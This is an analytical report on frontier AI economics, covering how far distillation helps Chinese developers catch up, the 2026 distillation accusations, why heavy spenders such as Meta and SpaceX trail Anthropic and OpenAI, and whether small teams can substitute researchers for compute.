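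Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs severalfold across a broad range of tasks, but probably not tenfold.

### Why followers still need reinforcement learning

Distillation trains a model to imitate another model's good answers, but reinforcement learning depends on the model's own attempts. The other model's answers can't replace those attempts because they don't show where the model being trained goes wrong. Nathan Lambert's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in Interconnects, explains that generating the attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning. A lab that is catching up has to pay for that compute itself, and also has to build the practice tasks and the software that checks the answers.

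Distillation is useful mainly for getting reinforcement learning started. A model learns nothing from problems it always fails, so developers first show it worked solutions until it sometimes succeeds. Beren (2026) says in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that most of the improvement comes after that. For example, *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the AIME 2024 score of Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model as 70.1 before the main stage of reinforcement learning and 85.1 after it. That stage used only 3,995 problems and 170 training steps.

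For small models, distillation works better than direct training, but it depends on a larger model that someone has already paid to train. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, while the same base model scored only 47% when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning alone. *DAPO* (2025) reports reaching 50% in half as many steps with an improved method. Alibaba found that distilling its larger Qwen3 models into small ones gave better results than the full training process and used a tenth of the chip-hours.

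The strongest model is not always the best teacher. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained students and teachers of many sizes and found that, past a certain point, a better teacher could produce a worse student because the student could no longer imitate it well. Lambert reports the same difficulty with reasoning models in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. Lambert also thinks distillation now contributes a smaller share of a model's final performance than it once did, because developers do much more reinforcement learning.

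### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the number of exchanges for each company. The last column converts these counts into tokens using Lambert's assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

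| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets, according to Anthropic | Estimated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically sensitive questions | 1.5–3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use, vision | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents | 130–325 billion |

Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses and other request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic concluded that the Chinese developers' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models. Outsiders can't check its records, and Anthropic competes with these companies and supports limits on chip exports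 to China. OpenAI and Google reported similar activity at about the same time.

The US government went further on 8 September, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling US AI models. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies considered distillation central to the companies' strategy.

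Osmonbekov reports that the agencies also claimed distillation had let DeepSeek understate its training cost at $5.6 million. But that figure covers only V3's final run, and it is consistent with the chip time a run of that size needs. Using American models' outputs could have made V3 cheaper to develop without making the figure for the final run wrong.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, described distillation as a common and neutral technique, and threatened countermeasures (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The foreign ministry dismissed them as "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026). In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek states that it did not intentionally add OpenAI's outputs to the last phase of V3's pretraining,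 though some of the web pages it had collected contained many answers from OpenAI's models. The statement does not cover DeepSeek's later models.

The commerce ministry also said that American companies distil Chinese models, and at least one has. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines, an American developer, used outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early fine-tuning of its Inkling model. That was legal because K2.5 is an open-weight model, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit competitors from using their models' outputs this way. Whether distillation is legitimate doesn't affect how much of the Chinese developers' progress it explains.

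Independent researchers generally think that distillation helps Chinese developers catch up but is not the main cause. In Interconnects, Lambert calls the effect of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. The amounts of data that Moonshot and MiniMax collected could meaningfully improve a model, since the comparable dataset for Olmo 3, which Lambert helped to develop, had only 20 billion tokens. Lambert still doubts that this data was crucial. Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, told the Senate that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up. Beren, whose company also distils other developers' models, thinks that losing access to American models would not slow Chinese developers much.

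These are informed judgments rather than measurements, because nobody has published a comparison of the same Chinese flagship model trained with and without American outputs. "Negligible" may also be too strong for DeepSeek. Its estimated 1.5–3.8 billion tokens are not far short of the 4 billion used to teach the Qwen models to reason, though DeepSeek's models had less to gain because they could already reason. The token counts are also uncertain. If the average exchange had only 1,000 tokens, all 16 million exchanges would total about 16 billion tokens, less than the Olmo 3 dataset.

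### Why a follower's budget understates the cost of the frontier

A follower's budget shows what it costs to reach a level of capability after somebody else has reached it. Busbridge and colleagues tested distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs. They found that when a teacher already existed, distillation produced a better student than ordinary training with the same compute, up to a limit that depended on the student's size. When they included the compute needed to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training was better. Distillation therefore saves money only if someone else has paid for the teacher or the teacher has other uses.

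The published cost of Olmo 3 leaves out a large amount of computing. Ettinger and colleagues calculate that 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips, or about 1.4 million chip-hours, would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Lambert reports that the team also used millions of chip-hours on a government supercomputer and on donated cloud computing to generate synthetic data. The chips differ, so the hours are not directly comparable, but generating the data may have taken more computing than training the model. Neither figure includes what other developers spent on the models that generated the data.

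Suppose a leader spends $5 billion on research and a follower matches its model eight months later for $500 million. The cost of getting there first with good judgment was probably somewhere between the two. Without the leader, the follower would have had to discover for itself which methods work, and would have had no stronger model to learn from. But some of the leader's money went on failed projects, on other products, or on work that rivals were also doing. Neither company's budget shows where in that range the cost falls.

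The leaders also depend on other people's work. All of them use the Transformer, which Google published in 2017. They also pay human experts, through data companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, to write solutions to difficult problems. Beren argues that Chinese developers could hire experts too, and use American models mainly because doing so is cheaper. If that is right, distillation saves a follower the extra money and time that hiring experts would take, not the full cost of developing the teacher model.

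### If the leaders withheld their best models

Leaders can make distillation harder by showing customers only a summary of a model's reasoning or the final answer. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports experiments that help show how well this works. A small Llama model scored 3% on primary-school mathematics problems after training only on questions and answers, but 52–55% after training on the full reasoning of commercial models. It had scored below 1% before this training, so part of the gain may have come from learning how to set out an answer. On harder problems, full reasoning raised the score only from 11% to 12–16%. The model learned less from summaries than from full reasoning, but they still helped. Other developers can also try to recover the hidden reasoning. Anthropic said that DeepSeek had asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers.

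A leader could instead keep its best model private or sell it only to selected customers. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that this would set Chinese developers back temporarily. It would hurt independent companies most, since large technology companies such as ByteDance have plenty of their own data. Followers could still learn from older models and from one another. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 at hacking even though Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos. But Moonshot may have learned some of these skills from models on general sale, so its result is only weak evidence that restricting access fails.

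Withholding a model also costs the leader revenue that helps pay for its compute. Lambert doubts that any leading developer will soon stop selling access to its models, and Toner warns that stricter checks on customers would block some legitimate ones. Longer delays before release would distort comparisons between developers, because the best released models could appear to be getting closer together while the leader's private model moved further ahead.

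## Why do some of the largest spenders not lead?

In 2025 Meta and xAI, which is now SpaceX's AI division, each spent more on data centres and equipment than Anthropic spent on its entire business. Yet in August 2026 Anthropic's best model led SpaceX's by six points and Meta's by seven on Epoch AI's capability index, which is five or six months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. Much of what SpaceX and Meta bought served other purposes or came too late to affect these models. Both companies also seem to have got less capability from their training compute than the leaders did.

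### SpaceX

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 to catch up with OpenAI. It merged with SpaceX in February 2026, and SpaceX now calls the division SpaceXSI. The investor Tunguz took the division's 2025 capital expenditure from SpaceX's prospectus. Space Daily's *SpaceX spent $15.8 billion building AI compute infrastructure in just three months* (2026) and Osmonbekov's *Grok Bot is growing fast* (2026) use later figures from SpaceX's quarterly filings.

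| Period | AI capital expenditure | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $12.7 billion | 0.4 gigawatts in June |
| January–March 2026 | $7.7 billion | 1.0 gigawatt in March |
| April–June 2026 | $15.8 billion | 1.4 gigawatts in June |
| July–September 2026 | $16.4 billion | Over 2 gigawatts expected by December |

xAI's early spending brought it close to the frontier. Grok 4, from July 2025, had the largest known training run of its time and scored 147 on Epoch AI's index, level with OpenAI's o3, which was three months older. A month later GPT-5 scored three points more. In July 2026 SpaceX released Grok 4.5, its largest model according to SiliconANGLE. Tunguz reported that it ranked fourth on Artificial Analysis' index, within six points of the leader. On Epoch AI's index, SpaceX's gap to the leader was also about six points that August, twice as large as a year before. The scores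 are imprecise enough that the gap may have grown by less, but there is no sign that it shrank while SpaceX's capacity more than tripled.

Musk has reached a similar view. On 23 November 2026 The New York Times reported that he had told staff SpaceX was falling behind in AI and could earn more by renting out its chips than by using them all for Grok (summarised in Ehsan, 2026, *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI*). In August he had briefly renamed an engineers' group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete". *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that some engineers had to justify their use of chips every week and that Musk threatened to dismiss anyone who wasted them. Musk may have exaggerated when scolding staff, but the benchmark results also suggest that SpaceX is behind.

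SpaceX began renting out chips in May 2026, when it agreed to rent Anthropic about 325,000 Nvidia chips for $1.25 billion a month. Weeks later it agreed to rent Google about 110,000 for $920 million a month, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune. The New York Times put Google's payment at about $800 million. Anthropic has since enlarged its contract and expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers the full capacity in December. That would be about $37 billion a year, nearly as much as Anthropic's total third-quarter compute bill at an annual rate.

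According to a passage from SpaceX's prospectus quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic has access to both Colossus 1, xAI's original data centre in Memphis, and the larger Colossus 2, where Grok 5 is in training. Observers at first thought that xAI would rent out only Colossus 1 and keep Colossus 2 for Grok. Part of SpaceX's capital expenditure therefore pays for compute that its competitors use, and comparing budgets would credit those chips to the wrong developer.

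Lange (2026), in *SpaceX Built an AI Business. Its Best Customers Are Grok's Competitors*, quotes Musk as expecting that "maybe 10%" of SpaceX's compute would go to training Grok. In October Musk told analysts that SpaceX aimed to divide its compute equally between its own AI products and outside customers. The two figures are compatible because SpaceX's half also has to serve users of Grok Bot, an AI agent with 800,000 paid weekly users. Ten per cent of SpaceX's capacity in June would be 0.14 gigawatts. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and used about half of its compute that year for research and development. Musk's 10% was a loose estimate and may not include experiments, but it suggests that SpaceX planned to train Grok on far less compute than its budget implies.

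### Meta

Meta spent about $72 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, over seven times the $9.7 billion that Epoch AI gives for all of Anthropic's expenses that year. But Meta's frontier lab, Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using slightly less compute than Anthropic at the end of the year, by Epoch AI's central estimates. Meta also needs chips to choose the posts and adverts that people see on Facebook and Instagram.

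Meta's Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, disappointed many developers. Meta had entered a special version of one model, Maverick, in Arena's public votes, where it ranked second, but the version that people could download ranked far lower. Llama 4 also launched without a reasoning version, seven months after OpenAI had shown its first reasoning model.

The downloadable Maverick came from a relatively modest training run. By Meta's figures, it uses 17 billion parameters for each token and trained on about 22 trillion tokens. The usual rule gives 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is two-thirds of the compute for DeepSeek-V3 and about a seventeenth of that for Meta's own Llama 3.1 405B. Meta put much more compute into Behemoth, a larger model that it used to teach the smaller ones. Behemoth has 288 billion active parameters and would have taken about 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train on 30 trillion tokens.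 That is slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which came out in May 2025. Meta announced Behemoth alongside the smaller models but held it back, so it paid for a training run on the scale of its competitors' without getting a comparable product.

Meta responded by hiring people from other AI companies. In June 2025 it paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. It also recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, reportedly offering some of them more than $100 million.

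Fourteen months later, Meta's best model scored 155.2 on Epoch AI's index, which the frontier had passed between December 2025 and February 2026. The score was close enough to the leaders to suggest a recovery from Llama 4, but about two points behind Moonshot, which has a small fraction of Meta's budget. These results are an early test of the hiring drive, because a new team needs time to prepare data, run experiments and train a model. Still, hiring leading researchers and giving them about a million H100s' worth of compute was not enough for Meta to take the lead within a year.

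Meta's newer releases suggest that it wants to reach many users as well as top the rankings. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts in October 2026 that Muse, an AI product launched on 8 September, had attracted 10 million users but was costly to run. Meta expects to make its use of compute ten times as efficient within a year. Rike and Buchanan (2026) report in *AI to ROI News & Analysis* that Meta announced Ember, a model for managing agents, in November.

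### Amazon and Microsoft

Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital expenditure in 2026 and Microsoft about $170 billion, more than most frontier developers spend in total. Both make their own models, but these have trailed those of the companies they fund. Much of their spending instead supports frontier development at those companies.

In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity from Amazon, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Five gigawatts would be more than two and a half times OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025. Amazon also invested another $5 billion in Anthropic, with an option to add up to $20 billion. Amazon earns money from Anthropic's success as both a supplier and a shareholder, so it has less need for its own models to lead.

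Microsoft had a similar arrangement with OpenAI, and until October 2025 their contract also barred Microsoft from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) on its own. Microsoft was one of the world's largest buyers of chips, but it had not tried to train a model on the largest scale. It said it trained MAI-1-preview, introduced in August 2025, on about 15,000 H100 chips, while OpenAI had used an estimated 40,000 to 100,000 for GPT-4.5. Microsoft's own capacity may not even meet its needs, since The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm* reports that Microsoft discussed leasing more from SpaceX in the summer of 2026.

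### Did Anthropic's budget or its models catch up first?

OpenAI and Anthropic are easier to compare because both put most of their money into frontier AI. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

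OpenAI's quarterly figures in the table assume that its spending grew steadily at that threefold rate during 2026 and totaled $50 billion for the year. Anthropic's first-quarter figure is its first-half spending minus its second-quarter compute expense.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic as a share of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute spending, 2025 | $9 billion | $4.1 billion | 46% |
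| Compute in use, end of 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 1.74 million | 1.19 million | 68% |
| Compute spending, January–March 2026 | About $7.9 billion | $3.3 billion | 42% |
| Compute spending, July–September 2026 | About $13.7 billion | $9.9 billion | 72% |

The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is wider in dollars than in chips. Anthropic may have paid less for each unit of computing. Or the chip estimates may be too high for Anthropic or too low for OpenAI, since their ranges are wide.

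Anthropic's models caught up with OpenAI's before its spending did. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model roughly tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at the top of Epoch AI's index. If spending affects models about one quarter later, as Denain and Wu assumed, the relevant spending is that up to March 2026, when Anthropic was spending less than half as much as OpenAI. In the third quarter, Anthropic still spent only 72% as much as OpenAI, and this figure overstates its relative amount of computing because it paid high prices for short-term compute.

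OpenAI's budget was about twice Anthropic's, which may have helped it regain the lead on Epoch AI's index in September. That month GPT-6 Astra, which came from OpenAI's largest training run, scored two points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. By November the two companies' best models were roughly level again, so the larger budget gave OpenAI at most a small, brief advantage on this measure.

Anthropic's smaller budget had a commercial cost. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said in February that it was "spending somewhat less than some of the other players", and in April OpenAI told investors that its greater compute was an advantage. Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, argued that underestimating demand would probably hurt Anthropic. In the third quarter, Anthropic rented $5.0 billion of compute at short notice, which accounted for much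 of that quarter's growth in its spending. According to Rijo, it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion in the third.

Popular models can also attract money for more compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute growth, even though the largest developers' planned spending far exceeds their profits. Anthropic's spending grew fastest after its models had caught up, so a chart of its budget against model quality in late 2026 would partly show the effect of quality on the budget.

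The budget may matter more for what Anthropic builds next. METR attributed about 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. The argument uses a formula proposed by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

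progress in methods ∝ labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Quadrupling research compute with labour unchanged would make methods improve about 1.9 times as fast. Anthropic's total compute spending grows about fourfold each year. The formula leaves out any increase in how hard new ideas are to find, which would cancel some of the gain. Tadepalli says the main conclusion doesn't depend on this formula, but it does depend on how much of Anthropic's growing budget went to research.

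### Why the largest budgets got less

Other uses of chips explain most of the difference at Amazon and Microsoft and a large part of it at Meta. They are a weaker explanation for SpaceX, which began renting out capacity only in May 2026. xAI was already getting poor results for its compute more than a year earlier. Grok 3 came out about a week before Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and scored three points lower, despite using an estimated 13 times as much training compute. Even if the true figure for Claude were ten times the estimate, Grok 3 would still have used more.

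The timing of SpaceX's spending can explain at most part of why xAI does not lead. About three-quarters of SpaceX's AI capital expenditure between January 2025 and September 2026 came in the last nine months of that period, and much of the equipment cannot have contributed to Grok 4.5, though it may help Grok 5. However, Grok 3 and Grok 4 already had the largest known training runs of their time, so xAI had a problem before most of this money could have had any effect.

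One possible reason is that xAI left much of its hardware idle. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* cites an internal memo putting utilisation of xAI's roughly 500,000 chips at about 11%. A researcher at a competing company called that appallingly low, though most developers struggle to exceed 40%. At 11%, 500,000 chips do as much work as about 140,000 chips at 40%. The low figure may partly reflect the kind of work the chips were doing, because 11% is within the range Denain and Wu give for reinforcement learning.

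Low utilisation explains why a developer gets little computing for its money, but not why a given amount of computing produces a weaker model. Epoch AI estimates how many operations went into training Grok 3 and Grok 4, and its estimates could be too high if xAI's chips sat idle more than it assumed. But even if the estimate for Grok 3 were three times the true figure, Grok 3 would still have used about four times the estimated training compute of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

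SpaceX also had trouble making its older equipment work together. The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* describes a Bloomberg report that the company had planned to train its most advanced Grok models by combining Colossus 1 with two other sites more than ten miles away. Ageing network equipment, delays between the sites and a mixture of Nvidia chip generations hindered the plan. Chips in a training run must keep exchanging results, so slow connections or slow chips can delay the rest. Inference, which means running a trained model to answer customers, can be split among separate groups of chips, so the site would be more useful for that than for training. SpaceX's newer data centres use a single generation of chips, so the problem may not last.

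The price difference between the two rental contracts fits this account. Anthropic's first contract cost about $3,800 per chip per month, and Google's cost about $8,400. Anthropic may have paid less because its share included older hardware, but rising rents or other contract terms could also explain the difference.

After these adjustments, the remaining factor is the quality of a developer's research, data and staff, which outsiders can hardly measure. The Decoder reports that SemiAnalysis found strong research talent at xAI but also high turnover, which it linked to 12-hour days and seven-day weeks. SemiAnalysis also found Grok 4 weaker than its competitors at coding. SpaceX has since closed a project to build AI companions, moved engineers to work on Grok's core abilities and agreed to pay $60 billion for Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, suggesting that it saw lack of focus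 and weakness in coding as real problems. Staff seem to be only part of the explanation, since Meta recruited leading researchers and still trailed a year later.

SpaceX may also have less reason than its competitors to aim for the best model. Musk has told staff to judge competitiveness by "revenue per GPU, not benchmarks". SpaceX said new computing equipment was paying for itself in less than a year, and Musk told analysts that the period might fall to six months in 2027. Space Daily points out that SpaceX based the first claim on early contracts and that its filing does not prove it. If the claim is roughly right, SpaceX could use the chips it keeps for Grok very profitably elsewhere.

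This incentive can also make a lag worse. A company with a weak model earns little per chip from it, so renting out chips becomes more attractive, and fewer are left for the next model. SpaceX's small allocation of chips for training Grok may therefore be as much a result of falling behind as a cause of it.

### Has anyone led without using a lot of compute?

Only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have led Epoch AI's index since November 2025. Epoch AI estimates that these three developers were using the most compute at the end of that year, followed by SpaceX and Meta. Moonshot passed Meta on the index with a final training run that was probably only 1–2% as large as GPT-6 Astra's. Heavy compute use may be necessary to lead, but it has not been enough for SpaceX or Meta.

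Anthropic is the nearest exception. Epoch AI is almost certain that Anthropic had much less compute than OpenAI in 2025, and its central estimates give Anthropic about two-thirds as much at the end of that year. But even the low end of the range for Anthropic, about 840,000 H100 equivalents, is more than twice what OpenAI had a year earlier. Anthropic's case shows that a developer can reach the top without the largest budget, but it isn't evidence that a small budget is enough.

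## Can a small team make up for a small budget?

Small groups have trained models for less than $10,000 that match much larger ones on mathematics and logic puzzles. Nobody has built a general-purpose model near the frontier that cheaply. DeepSeek, the usual example of a lean team, had few employees but a lot of compute per employee.

### Few people is not the same as little compute

DeepSeek had 160 people in early 2025, soon after it released R1, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Unicorn DeepSeek Is on the Hunt for 150 Engineers*. SemiAnalysis' estimate of $1.6 billion for the company's servers works out at about $10 million per employee, or $2 million a year if spread over five years.

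The table divides the research compute spending that Denain and Wu reported by each company's headcount at about the same time.

| Developer | Employees | Research compute spending | Per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1,700 (September 2024) | $5 billion (2024) | $2.9 million |
| MiniMax | 385 (September 2025) | $141 million (year to September 2025) | $370,000 |
| Z.ai | 883 (June 2025) | $216 million (year to June 2025) | $240,000 |

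OpenAI had more than four times as many employees as MiniMax but spent 35 times as much on research compute, or about eight times as much per employee. The headcounts include sales and support staff, so compute per researcher was higher than these per-employee figures at all three companies. DeepSeek's $2 million isn't strictly comparable because its servers also handled customers' requests. But even if only half of the servers were used for research, DeepSeek had several times as much research compute per employee as MiniMax or Z.ai.

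Some American startups have even more money per person. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had about 20 employees in early 2025 and had raised about $3 billion by April, or about $150 million per employee. Thinking Machines, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, started with about 30 people in February 2025 and raised about $2 billion that July. Neither has led Epoch AI's index, but because both are small teams with large budgets, their success or failure is weak evidence of whether a developer can succeed without much money.

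DeepSeek is also expanding its small team. In June 2026, it raised 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in its first financing round and announced that it would at least double the size of every department. The advertised jobs included building data centres in Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans* (2026). In September, the head of its new agents team advertised another 150 engineering posts. He told applicants that data, training workloads and user numbers were growing so fast that the company's existing systems might not cope. A team of 160 could build R1, but DeepSeek evidently doesn't think so few people can keep improving its models while serving 129 million monthly users.

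### What a few thousand dollars can buy

The Tiny Recursive Model has only 7 million parameters; GPT-3 has 25,000 times as many. It solves ARC puzzles, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on an annual competition, the model starts with a guess at the answer and a set of working notes in the form of numbers. A small network updates the notes several times, using the puzzle and the current guess, and then revises the guess. It can repeat this cycle up to 16 times. Reusing the same network gives the model many steps of computation without adding parameters.

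The model introduced in *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) solved 45% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of those in the harder ARC-AGI-2, and the paper won the competition's first prize for papers. It credits two Canadian organisations, Mila and the Digital Research Alliance of Canada, with some of the computing resources. Training on ARC took four H100 chips about three days, which would cost roughly $600 at $2 per chip-hour.

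The model can't hold a conversation, write a program or answer a question about chemistry. It also learns a separate label for each puzzle, so it has to train on a puzzle's examples before attempting that puzzle. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) attributes part of the score to these labels and to extra computation during the test. The approach has so far worked much less well on harder puzzles. In CAISI's tests the following year, GPT-5.5 scored 79% on ARC-AGI-2, about ten times the small model's score.

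Researchers at the Chinese social media company Weibo built VibeThinker-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) reports that the model cost less than $8,000 to develop and beat DeepSeek's R1 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. R1 uses about 25 times as many parameters for each token. The researchers first trained their model to produce varied solutions to the same problem, so that some were likely to be right, then used reinforcement learning to make the correct ones more likely.

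The $8,000 excludes the cost of the model they started from, which Alibaba had already trained for mathematics. Pretraining a model of that size on 18 trillion tokens, as Alibaba did for its Qwen2.5 series, takes about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Under Denain and Wu's assumptions about chips and prices, that costs $200,000 to $900,000, or 25 to 110 times the $8,000.

*VibeThinker-3B* (2026) reports that a larger version of the model scored above 89% on four mathematics tests, among the best results of any model, but only 70% on a test that requires a lot of knowledge. An additional technique raised that to 73%, still well behind the strongest large models. Mathematics suits small models because a program can check the answers, which makes training cheap, and because a few methods solve many problems. But a model has to store each fact in its parameters or look it up. The results show that small groups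 can produce excellent specialised models, usually by building on a general model that somebody else paid for.

### How much compute a new idea needs

A small group can also contribute a method that larger developers then use. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the total FLOP used to develop each of 36 pretraining improvements in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3, and the speed of the hardware involved.

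Half of the 36 innovations would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model, or with only eight H100 chips. Renting eight H100s for a year at $2 an hour each costs about $140,000, which a university department could afford. The compute needed for the more demanding innovations doubled each year, but the training compute of notable models has grown more than fourfold a year, so these innovations need a shrinking share of the compute used in a frontier training run.

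Barnett concludes that compute limits alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The evidence is less encouraging for a small developer that wants to lead. The list of innovations includes only ideas that worked, and a developer also has to pay for the ones that fail. Half the innovations needed more compute than these limits allow. Because some methods save more compute at larger scale, a larger competitor could read a small team's paper, test the idea at full size and gain more from it.

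### Can researchers replace compute?

If a developer hires ten times as many researchers without buying more chips, the gain depends on how well researchers can substitute for compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution (σ), the percentage by which a company changes the ratio of its two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If σ is 2 and wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, the company will use about 2% more compute per researcher.

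A standard formula combines the two inputs into a single amount of research effort:

research effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

K is compute and L is the number of researchers, each relative to its starting level. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L. The table shows the research effort from ten times as many researchers with the same compute, and how far that effort could rise with unlimited researchers.

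| σ | Effort with ten times the researchers | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 times | No limit |
| 0.89 | 2.9 times | About 300 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No gain | No gain |

When σ is above 1, researchers and chips are substitutes, so researchers short of chips can design better experiments or run smaller ones. When σ is below 1, researchers and chips are complements, and added researchers spend more of their time waiting for other people's experiments to finish.

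In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how far the companies shifted towards compute as it became much cheaper relative to researchers. Their first estimate was 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes.

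Their second estimate points the other way. Researchers may need to test ideas on models close to the size of the frontier, and those models keep growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced research compute with the number of frontier-sized experiments it could pay for:

experiments = research compute / training compute of the company's models

If both amounts grow tenfold, the researchers can run no more of these experiments than before. Each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each FLOP became cheaper. On this measure σ was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

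Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu's estimate for that year suggests that OpenAI's experiments used far more compute than its final runs did. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio were constant, but if it changed over time, it could distort both results. The second estimate also controls for training compute, which leaves research compute no room to vary because it is assumed to be a fixed share of training compute. The result therefore depends on how headcount moved with wages and chip prices, and contains no independent information about experiments.

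The first estimate also depends on how compute is priced. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price another way, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, although σ moved from above 1, where the inputs are substitutes, to below 1, where they are complements. The lower estimate is about one standard error (0.1) below 1, the value that *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumed in an earlier model of research. The formula Tadepalli used for Anthropic's acceleration also assumes a σ of 1.

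Whichever estimate is right, it doesn't favour a small team with few chips. If researchers can easily replace compute, a developer that can't get chips should hire as many researchers as possible. If researchers can't easily replace compute, a small team may suit a small cluster, since extra people would have no compute to test their ideas, but the developer will still do less research than its larger competitors.

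### Lean teams and large ones

Supporters of small teams argue that small teams decide faster. A company of 160 people has about 13,000 possible pairs of colleagues, while one of 1,700 has 1.4 million, and a large company needs managers and meetings to keep people from duplicating work. Whitfill and Wu's model allows for this by raising research effort to a power λ, which is at most 1. If λ were 0.5, doubling the effort would make research only 1.4 times as fast. Whitfill and Wu did not estimate λ, so the size of this penalty at AI companies is unknown.

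A shortage of chips also encourages efficiency, as DeepSeek's compressed attention suggests. But this advantage comes from having little compute, and a large team with few chips would feel the same pressure.

Large developers can afford more specialists, while in a small team the person who invents a method may also have to repair the computing cluster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes the steps between an idea and a better model. Researchers have to design the improvement, write tests for it, build the infrastructure to try it at scale, catch faults during training and add it to the main run. A failure at any step can hold up the whole process.

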